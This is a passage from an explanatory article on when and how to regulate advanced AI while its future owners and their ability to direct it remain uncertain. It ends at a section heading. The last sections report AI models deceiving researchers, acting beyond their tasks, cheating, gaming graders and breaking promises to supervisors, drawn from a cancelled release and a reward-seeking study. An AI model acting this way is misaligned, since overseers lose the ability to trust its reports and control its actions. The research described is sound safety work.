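# When to regulate advanced AI while its future owners and their control over it are uncertain

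## The question of when to regulate AI before its owners are known

The question of when to regulate AI is whether governments should adopt binding rules for the most capable artificial intelligence systems now, later or in stages. As with other technologies, nobody knows how capable the systems will become or what harm they will do. Lawmakers must also decide whom an AI law should apply to, although nobody can say with confidence who will own the most powerful systems in ten years or how well those owners will be able to control them. At the end of 2026, a few private companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, build most of these systems, and American lawmakers have drafted their bills around that fact.

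One such bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over, on request, their code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. A developer that stayed out of the programme could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. This is close to a licence, although the bill requires developers only to take part in the tests, not to pass them. As of June 2026, the bill tracker LegisLetter listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee.

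If Congress passed the bill and the government then took over the laboratories, the Energy Department would be testing its own government's systems, and any fine would move from one public account to another. The bill requires the testing programme to draw up options for managing superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization". If instead anyone could download equally capable models, the Department could hardly test thousands of anonymous users running copies abroad. The bill does cover a developer who publishes a model from within the United States, because it counts an open-source release as a deployment. If the companies kept their systems but could not make them follow instructions, a fine of $1 million a day would give them a strong reason to comply but would not help them do so.

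### Ownership, control and directability

Discussions of "who controls AI" tend to conflate three unknowns. Ownership is legal title to an AI system, its weights or the company that runs it, with the right to the profits. Control is the practical ability to decide what the system does, which the legal owner may not have. Directability is how reliably the system does what the people entitled to instruct it intend. For example, a company could own a model that a defence ministry controls under an emergency order, and the model could still do something neither of them intended.

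*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, similarly separates technical unknowns, such as how hard it is to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend, from "deployment" unknowns about who will develop advanced AI and how they will use it. It does so because these unknowns determine which interventions are appropriate or even possible.

The first uncertainty is who will own the AI companies. Licensing suits private companies because they want something the state can withhold and the regulator is separate from them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, relies on this arrangement. One of its supporters, Congressman Scott Franklin, praised it in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte for "focusing only on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. The bill's duties depend on catastrophic risk, which the official summary from the Office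 of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines as a foreseeable risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, as does California's frontier AI statute, which CounselStack reproduces. The exclusion is modest while private firms own the laboratories. If the government owned them, much of the danger would fall outside the definition as long as officials acted lawfully. A rule for that future would have to bind the state itself, as a constitutional limit does, for instance by requiring the legislature's consent before the executive uses an AI system against citizens. Proposals for the public to hold stakes in AI companies would make the state both regulator and part-owner.

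A developer can lose control of an AI model while still owning it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights, the developer may keep the copyright but have no say in how others use their copies. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) concluded that once such models are released, companies and governments can do little to control their impact. It is then too late to license the developer, and the rule has to apply to users, most obviously through liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes. Liability works poorly against people who are hard to find or too poor to pay. Lawmakers can also regulate whoever owns the chips, as long as running a capable model takes a lot of hardware. The U.S. Senate bill already calls for proposals on continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing.

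Poor directability is the hardest case for a lawmaker, because no one the law could regulate can promise how the system will behave. The text of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office lists a model "evading control" of its developer or user among the catastrophic risks. A penalty after the event does little against a system that its owner cannot stop, so rules for this future have to apply when someone decides whether to train or run it. They probably also have to apply across borders, since one state's restraint does not stop another from building the same system, which makes a treaty between governments the natural instrument.

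### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, companies have invested in the technology and other technologies have come to depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

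Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complained that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as early, and this vagueness matters for AI. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) treats the early stage as over because modern AI is already in wide use, and argues that strict regulation now would shut down more of the good uses, such as scientific research, than of the wasteful or malicious ones. This is a fair description of chatbots and coding tools, but it is much less convincing for the systems of the 2030s, whose owners nobody can yet name. Lawmakers in 2026 are therefore late to regulate some AI and early to regulate the rest, and they may have to deal with both in a single statute.

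Writers on AI often cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely his answer to it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he did not think it insurmountable. Since he doubted that anyone could foresee a technology's effects in detail, he advised choosing and managing technologies so that mistakes would be cheap to discover and correct. In Genus and Stirling's account, this meant keeping several technical options open, moving in small steps, and preferring options with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Where nobody could know that cost beforehand, he favoured options with low fixed costs, which limit the money lost if a decision is reversed. He also wanted monitoring and public argument to continue after a technology was established, with less deference to experts who worked for its promoters.

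Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain influence over the powerful. Liebert and Schmidt suspected that anyone who applied Collingridge's criteria strictly might develop no new technologies at all.

Experience since 1980 suggests that technologies are easier to control than the dilemma implies, though not in every case. Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer, reviewed the record in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The dilemma held for car exhaust. By the time Arie Haagen-Smit discovered in the 1950s how exhaust formed the smog over Los Angeles, millions of dirty cars were on the road. Cleaning them up was slow and contentious, as it usually is when scientists identify a new kind of harm from something already in mass use.

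Parson counts the safety of civilian nuclear reactors as a success, which is more surprising because Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology. Parson puts the projected radiation deaths among the public from Three Mile Island and Fukushima at about zero. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident, with about 4,000 further deaths projected, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. Engineers never fully understood how a reactor might fail, but they could build in several layers of protection. The danger was also concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators, and hardly anyone opposed strict control as such. Parson excludes waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons from this success, and he concedes that a few decades may be too short a time to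 judge rare disasters.

Nuclear plants are few in number, and while a few companies run the most capable AI models in large data centres, a regulator could copy a good deal from nuclear safety. If anyone can download the same capability, a better comparison is another of Parson's examples, the gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. For those kits, he saw only two broad choices, to intervene earlier in research or to hope for the best. Who ends up holding AI will therefore partly determine how severe the dilemma is. Ownership also complicates Collingridge's preference for many small units over a few large ones. Small units reduce the damage from each mistake, but with AI they may also leave nobody able to correct it.

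### Waiting, early regulation and adaptive regulation

The argument about timing relies on two ideas from economics, option value and irreversibility. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A town that delays building a bridge can still choose the site next year, when it may know more about where the traffic goes. A harm, a rule or a distribution of power is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or can do so only with great difficulty. Delay keeps the town's options open only while nothing irreversible happens; if a developer buys the best site in the meantime, the town can no longer choose it. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Laws can also be hard to reverse, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures.

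Waiting means adopting no binding rules specific to advanced AI until its harms or the form of the industry are clearer. Existing laws still apply in the meantime. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work on global AI governance, observes that AI mostly transforms activities that already fall under some jurisdiction, unlike space travel in its early days. Early regulation means that a legislature adopts binding rules before the harm they address, or the form of the industry, is well known. Adaptive regulation means adopting rules with a built-in procedure for changing them as evidence arrives. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) presents such flexibility as one of two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma. The other is to study possible futures as early as possible.

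Actual bills mix the approaches. The U.S. Senate bill would impose its testing duty at once, which is early regulation. It would also require a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with yearly updates, and the programme would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Yet the Energy Secretary could replace the 10²⁶ threshold only if Congress enacted a resolution approving the change. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), that act would let an official adjust the same threshold by rule. This would be faster, and it would give more power to whoever holds the office.

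Advocates of the three approaches disagree mainly over what society will learn in the coming years, how soon, and what it will lose in the meantime. Someone who expects clear lessons within a couple of years, and only reversible harm before then, has good reason to wait, and there are formal models of the value of waiting. Someone who expects the decisive evidence to be a disaster will want rules beforehand. The adaptive approach also assumes that governments will actually change the rules when the evidence comes in. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the problem an "evidence dilemma" because measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities jump.

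Delaying regulation does not by itself produce evidence about AI's risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recalls that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before they had detected any, and that this prediction led people to look for it. The paper argues that governments should shape the AI field so that evidence about risk comes to light. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center adds that most AI expertise is in private companies, so a government that waits may learn much less than the firms it means to regulate.

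The unknowns also differ in how they can be resolved. Waiting will reveal much about who owns the leading systems, but somebody has to test whether the owners can direct them, and tests that are adequate for today's models may not be adequate for later ones. Ownership also depends partly on what lawmakers decide, since a costly licence could drive out small firms and nationalisation would make the state the owner.

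### The timing of rules and the timing of the technology

When to regulate AI is a separate question from when the technology arrives, but people confuse the two because a common reason for slowing AI down is to give lawmakers time. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, roughly AI that would match or outdo people at most mental work. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) contrasted the bill with calls from industry and government for a pause in the most advanced development. The ban would be permanent, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), and a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry. Such a ban determines whether the technology is developed at all, whereas a reporting duty or a testing requirement can take effect years before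 the technology arrives and leave the pace of development largely to the companies.

Some proposals combine early regulation with limited delay. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though they had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a rule could take effect early but delay the technology only one model at a time, and each block could be challenged in federal court.

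Someone can consistently want early rules and rapid development, or a long pause and few rules until it ends. But a pause changes the case for waiting to regulate, because it gives lawmakers more time before any irreversible step while delaying what they could learn only from the building and testing of the next systems. If only some developers observe the pause, it may also change who owns the most powerful systems when development resumes.

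## How far the future owners of powerful AI can be predicted

The private companies that build most of the leading AI models may keep owning them, or the state may take shares in those companies. A government could also build such systems in a national project, or several governments could build them through an international consortium. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could also have powerful AI. Some of these futures can coexist. For example, a state could own part of the leading companies while people everywhere run free models that are a few months behind those companies' models.

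| Form of ownership | Who holds the title | Who takes the profits | Who has the right to give orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or listed company | The company, and through it the shareholders | Shareholders, after tax | Managers, under directors whom the voting shareholders usually choose |
| Company with a state stake | The same, with the state as one shareholder | Shareholders, including the state | Managers, and the state if its shares carry votes or a veto |
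| National project | One state | That state's treasury | The government of the day, within the law |
| International consortium | A joint body under a treaty | Member states, on agreed terms | A board on which the members vote |
| Open-weight model | The developer keeps any copyright, and users hold copies | Anyone who sells a service built on the model | Each user, over that user's copy |

Even in an ordinary company, the profits and the authority can go to different people. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about 26% of the shares and Microsoft held about 27%, but the foundation has the right to appoint the directors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that anyone can buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, but a few holders keep the controlling stakes. AGI (artificial general intelligence)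 is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

State stakes in AI companies are already common in China. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a study of Chinese AI firms that had taken both government and private venture capital. The government invested first in 71% of them, and such investments often give the state a say in decisions. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026.

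Writers usually model a national project on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. So a nation can own a project that very few of its elected representatives direct. For a consortium, writers often cite Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network and gave its members votes in proportion to their investment and use. The Soviet Union and its allies responded with their own network, Intersputnik.

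### What keeps the number of owners small

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before any customer pays, while serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. If training cost a hypothetical $10 billion, a company with a billion users would have to recover $10 from each, and one with 50 million would have to recover $200.

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), argued that such economies of scale push the market towards concentration, as do economies of scope, which arise because one general model can serve many industries. They worried that the market might tip towards a single leader, and that companies which also owned chips, cloud services or popular software might shut rivals out. But they also described fierce competition among the leading developers. Their analysis supports a forecast that few companies will own the most advanced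 models, but it is much less useful for predicting which companies those will be, or whether there will be one or six.

Spending has since grown. The Congressional Research Service puts 2025 spending on AI infrastructure by the major American technology companies at about $420 billion. It cites projections for 2026 of close to $600 billion in the United States and more than $1 trillion worldwide.

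Companies own most of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that their share of the computing power in its data set rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the true shares could differ considerably. Still, the data would have to be extremely wrong for a third country to have the computing power to lead.

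### How quickly others catch up

Catching up costs much less than being first. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of using a model, which somebody still has to train. But a follower can learn from methods others have published, and a user can download weights that another company paid to train.

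Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. The real gap is probably wider, because these comparisons use published models and the leading laboratories keep stronger ones to themselves.

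Forecasts of who will own powerful AI depend on whether "powerful" means the best model of the day or a fixed level of ability. A small number of organisations will probably continue to own the best model. But a fixed ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer network, starts with one or two companies and may be on thousands of private machines within a year or so. A licence that binds only frontier developers can contain that ability for about as long as it takes to spread beyond them. If that takes six months and a legislature needs two years to pass the law, the ability will have spread before the law takes effect.

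The lag could change, however, because it depends on a few developers, most of them Chinese, continuing to give away models that cost them a lot to train. They could stop for commercial reasons or because their government told them to.

### A government's power over companies on its soil

A state can take over a company within its borders, which gives forecasters some basis for predicting who will ultimately control AI if it becomes powerful enough. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note marked as work in progress, considers what would happen if AI rapidly improved itself and left its owner far ahead of everyone else. The owner might then become, in effect, a world government. According to the note, a private company is least likely to reach that position, because its government has far more armed force, can monitor the company, and can seize it or threaten to. The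 note predicts that if a private company reaches AGI first, the government will step in and end up running a hastily organized project without other countries.

The argument gives better support for what a government could do than for what it would do. Officials would have to notice in time, agree among themselves, and be willing to act before the company had become useful to them or too powerful to confront. Courts can also intervene. President Truman seized the American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. Congress could authorise a seizure that a president could not order alone, but the forecast would then depend on whether Congress would do so.

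A government can also direct a company without buying shares in it. Bostrom lists how the US government already steers arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, and places its own staff in their factories. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make them put government orders first. It is therefore much safer to predict that the state will gain influence over AI companies than that it will own them.

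### Bostrom's open global investment model

Investors have some reason to fear a government takeover. Bostrom thinks AI companies may be more exposed to one than arms manufacturers are, because they may earn enormous profits while employing few people for their size, and voters may blame them for lost jobs. He proposes an "open global investment" model, in which one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by the host government, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. He considers the present arrangement a rough approximation of this model and would move it closer.

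The shares could come in classes with different voting power. In Bostrom's example, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy class A shares, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Founders could receive some of the class C shares. These voting weights would sharply separate control from profit. If, for illustration, class C made up 1% of the shares and class A the rest, class C holders would receive 1% of the profits and cast about 91% of the votes.

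Bostrom wants to make it as difficult as possible for a government to seize the AI company. Rich and influential people at home and abroad would own shares, so they would lose money if a government seized it. The United States would pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. The company could keep patents and even model weights in foreign subsidiaries and spread its data centres over several countries. He also suggests giving cryptographic keys to a group of countries and having the data centres run only while enough of those countries keep sending signed messages. No country could stop the data centres alone, but two-thirds of the group acting together might.

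These protections suit mines and factories better than AI. A government that has a copy of the weights and enough chips at home to run them has most of what it wanted from the seizure, whatever happens to the data centres abroad. Moving data centres overseas would also weaken the host government's power to halt an unsafe system, a power Bostrom wants it to keep. And a legislature can repeal a pledge. The best protection in his scheme is probably the large number of influential people who would own shares, but it works only as long as they have more influence than everyone else.

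Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans held equal stakes in a national project and foreigners held none, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. But this estimate only measures who owns shares, and shares with extra votes could leave control far more concentrated.

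Forethought argues tentatively that because an AI project might become a world government, there is reason to favour one run by a coalition of democratic governments, with fixed and weighted votes and an agreement that expires and has to be renegotiated. It does not claim that such a project would be best overall. It objects to a private project on the grounds that nobody designed corporate governance to handle political power, and that if an AI company gained decisive power over the world, its chief executive or largest shareholders would hold that political power. Bostrom replies in effect that an international project would be slow to set up, hard to protect from spies and unattractive to those who now hold power. Both arguments can be right, but Bostrom's is a better guide to what will happen, because his own model needs little new agreement between states while an international project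 needs a great deal.

### The record of forecasts since 2024

In the best-known forecast of a government takeover, *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because the national security establishment would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. He allowed that this might not be literal nationalisation and could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with its contractors. That flexibility makes the forecast harder to refute. Two months later, the think tank Convergence Analysis predicted a milder outcome in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), in which the US government would leave the laboratories privately owned and gradually combine various means of controlling them.

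By December 2026 the United States had not nationalised any frontier developer, though Aschenbrenner's forecast still has up to two years to run. The government has, however, gained control over what the companies may do with their models. In July 2026 the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The Commerce Department had just lifted its export controls on an Anthropic model, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. So far, events fit soft nationalisation better than a Manhattan Project.

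AI companies have also changed their own ownership. OpenAI completed its restructuring in 2025. In February 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, became part of the rocket company SpaceX, so a 2024 forecast about "xAI's shareholders" would now refer to the wrong people. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Bostrom had given the reason a year earlier, writing that few private investors could keep up once developers needed hundreds of billions of dollars.

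*Fortune* reported that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 showed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Commitments on this scale make it easier to predict who will have computing power in 2028 but harder to predict who will own the company, because a firm that cannot meet its obligations may have to merge, sell itself or ask for public money.

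Forecasters who thought mainly about government projects paid less attention to the spread of open-weight models among ordinary businesses. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to adapt. According to *The Record*, the chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work. An American law that licensed only American developers would not cover the Chinese developer, and the American company running the model might not consider itself an AI developer.

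### The proposals for public stakes in 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the state to intervene for national security reasons, but when American politicians discussed public ownership in 2026, they focused mostly on money and jobs. President Trump told reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a 50% public stake earlier that week. Few people in 2024 would have predicted that the two men would agree on the principle of public ownership.

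Trump has discussed voluntary stakes in the companies, while Sanders would compel them to hand over stock, according to Axios's *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). NOTUS reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first put the idea to Trump in early 2025. In the talks that followed, officials discussed having the companies give up shares voluntarily, perhaps to fund a dividend for every American household.

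In early July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. Deutscher calculated that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. OpenAI wanted other laboratories to give up similar stakes. A 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion, but Anthropic and the White House had not discussed one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

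The administration has made similar deals before. It took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts direct federal stakes in more than a dozen companies, which the administration obtained through the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act and by converting government loans into shares. The administration acquired the Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, but Axios reports that a deal with the AI laboratories would probably need an act of Congress.

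Sanders's bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would go much further. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). They would pay a one-time tax in stock, which would give a public fund half of each company. A business with other operations would have to separate out its AI operations so that the tax fell only on those. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members with the Senate's consent. The fund would have votes and seats on company boards, and Sanders wants it to use them to stop developments that would put many people out of work.

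Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026). At the valuations Deutscher used, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic are together worth only about $0.9 trillion, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies, presumably the AI businesses of firms like Google and Meta. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, about $350 billion, which roughly matches Sanders's promise of $1,000 a person. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

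A lawmaker can infer little about control from the size of a public stake. Under the reported 5% plan, the public would share in the profits, but nobody has said whether the shares would carry votes. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto plant closures and some other business decisions, which gives it considerable control with hardly any claim on profits. Sanders's bill would give the state both control and a claim on profits. It is also the kind of confiscatory tax that Bostrom, in his model, asks governments to promise not to impose, and it would fall on foreign shareholders and pension funds as well as on founders.

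None of these proposals was close to becoming law or a signed agreement when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them at the end of August 2026. The White House had published no details as of July. The Service warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's bill, S. 4825, as unconstitutional if it passed. Roll Call had judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

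The November elections somewhat improved the ownership bill's prospects. Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him in January 2027, when he tries again to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. But bills die when a Congress ends, so he will have to reintroduce the ownership bill, and Trump can veto it until January 2029. A small voluntary stake looks the most likely of the proposed plans to succeed over the next two years, because the president and at least one of the companies want it.

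A government's stake in an AI company could change who owns AI in other countries. Quartz suggests that if the US government bought a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, its allies might come to distrust American AI as the United States distrusts Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Some of them might then fund national models or use open-weight models they could run themselves.

### What can be forecast over two years and over ten

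The general structure of the AI industry is fairly predictable until the end of 2028. A small number of companies in the United States and China will probably train the most capable models, because they have the chips, the data centres and the contracts for more. Open-weight models will probably reach similar capabilities within about a year. The US government will probably keep some influence over which models American companies release, whether or not it owns shares in them. Who will own these companies is less certain, as was shown when xAI became part of SpaceX.

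The AI industry can change a great deal in ten years. In December 2016, OpenAI was a year-old non-profit lab and Anthropic did not exist. A forecaster could have named Google as a likely leader, since it already owned the AI lab DeepMind, and could have guessed that large amounts of computing power would matter. But the forecaster would have needed remarkable luck to predict that OpenAI would become a public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation, or that Chinese companies would give their models away to American businesses.

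Over the next ten years, a lawmaker can expect three things, though none is certain. AI abilities that are rare today will become cheap and widely held. Governments will keep the physical power to seize companies and data centres on their territory, unless one of those companies becomes stronger than the state. Frontier AI will have few owners as long as training it remains very expensive. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the leading developer might extend its lead, or the new methods might leak and let followers catch up faster, and the evidence available in 2026 does not settle which.

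Some of the largest changes in ownership depend on decisions that a few people could make quickly. A president could agree to take 5% of OpenAI for the government, subject to a vote in Congress, or sign a bill that takes half. The Supreme Court could strike that bill down. The Chinese government could forbid its companies to publish weights, which would lengthen the open-weight lag for everyone. Trends in cost and computing do little to help predict such decisions, and a lawmaker who waits for the decisions to become predictable may learn of them only when they are announced.

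## How far owners will be able to direct their systems

The owner of an AI company directs its models only through other people. The shareholders, or the state if it has taken over, choose directors, who appoint managers. The managers tell engineers what to build, and the engineers train a model that takes instructions from millions of users. The owner's control can fail at any of these steps, and the law can correct some of these failures much better than others.

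### From the shareholders to the users

Directors may serve themselves, or they may lose a fight with the managers they are supposed to supervise. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. To guard against self-serving directors, company law imposes fiduciary duties, which require them to act loyally and carefully on behalf of the company and its shareholders. Shareholders can sue directors or vote them out. These duties are looser at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose, and they can usually defend a decision by pointing to one or the other. If the state owns the company, legislators have to supervise it, and they may know very little about what the state owns, as happened with the Manhattan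 Project.

Engineers can leak a model's weights, test it inadequately or secretly train it to favour them. Employment contracts and criminal law cover such conduct once someone discovers it, but a hidden loyalty in a trained model may be very hard to detect. A company can sue or cut off customers who break its terms of use, but not people who run a downloaded copy. When a model injures someone, liability law may make the company or the user pay.

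Legal penalties don't work on the model itself. Directors and engineers obey partly because they could lose money, their careers or their freedom if they don't. A model has none of these to lose, so the law can only penalise the people who build or use it, even though they may have done everything the law required. The economist Robin Hanson has compared AI takeovers to boardroom coups, but the comparison is limited because a court can order a usurping director out of office. Engineers have to rely mainly on training, and whether training works is a technical question. Even if it worked perfectly, there would still be a legal and political question about who should have the last word when the maker, the customer and the state disagree.

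### Whether training makes a model do what its developer intends

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The model was supposed to handle complex tasks with less human help than its predecessor. In internal tests it reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

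OpenAI's managers were still in charge of the company, since researchers raised concerns and the company gave up a product. But the managers could not direct the model well enough to sell it. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result, so the outcome depended on its willingness to hold back a product while its rivals kept releasing theirs. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's engineers may well have corrected the faults, but a model can also pass such tests because it has learned what testers look for, and a good score is not enough to tell which happened.

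That possibility arises from the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes that the model will learn to do the task as intended, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader will reward. The two produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, uses the term "reward-seeker" for a model that aims for a high score from the grader, and presents a way to detect one.

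The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed to match. They first described a fictional world in which, for example, the grader preferred one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. A language model wrote about 4,600 invented articles, memos and transcripts about each party's preference, and the researchers trained a copy of the tested model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example. The researchers had to include a second party with a different preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users shared it.

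The score is logit R₁ − logit R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the first and second copies' answers in the style the first copy's grader supposedly likes, and logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive score means that the model leans toward the style its grader supposedly likes. The researchers used logarithms of odds because a habit already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move on an ordinary percentage scale.

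The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open-weight model that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later snapshots favoured the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. The results changed comparatively little when the researchers set the other parties against one another.

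In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then either keep its word or use the tool to finish the job. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. Switching from the second pair of beliefs to the first multiplied the odds of a broken promise by roughly 68 in the late snapshot and by about two in the early one. The late snapshot had already been breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any invented documents.

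The study does not show how often the public version of o3 would break a promise, because the snapshots had no safety training and nearly all the tests involved coding. o3 is also several generations old by the end of 2026. The results still give a reason to expect trouble with later systems, since guessing what the grader will reward raises scores in almost any kind of task and developers keep adding reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase, and they doubt that standard safety training will be enough, because a competent reward-seeker can score perfectly in that training too. They point out that the evaluator METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. However, a trend within one training run is weak evidence about the models of 2030, particularly if developers change their methods.

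A reward-seeking model can be quite obedient. The late snapshot mostly kept its promise once it believed the grader cared about promises. But it obeyed whoever it thought was grading its work, and that might not be the owner. It is also hard to predict what such a model would do if it believed nobody was grading.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

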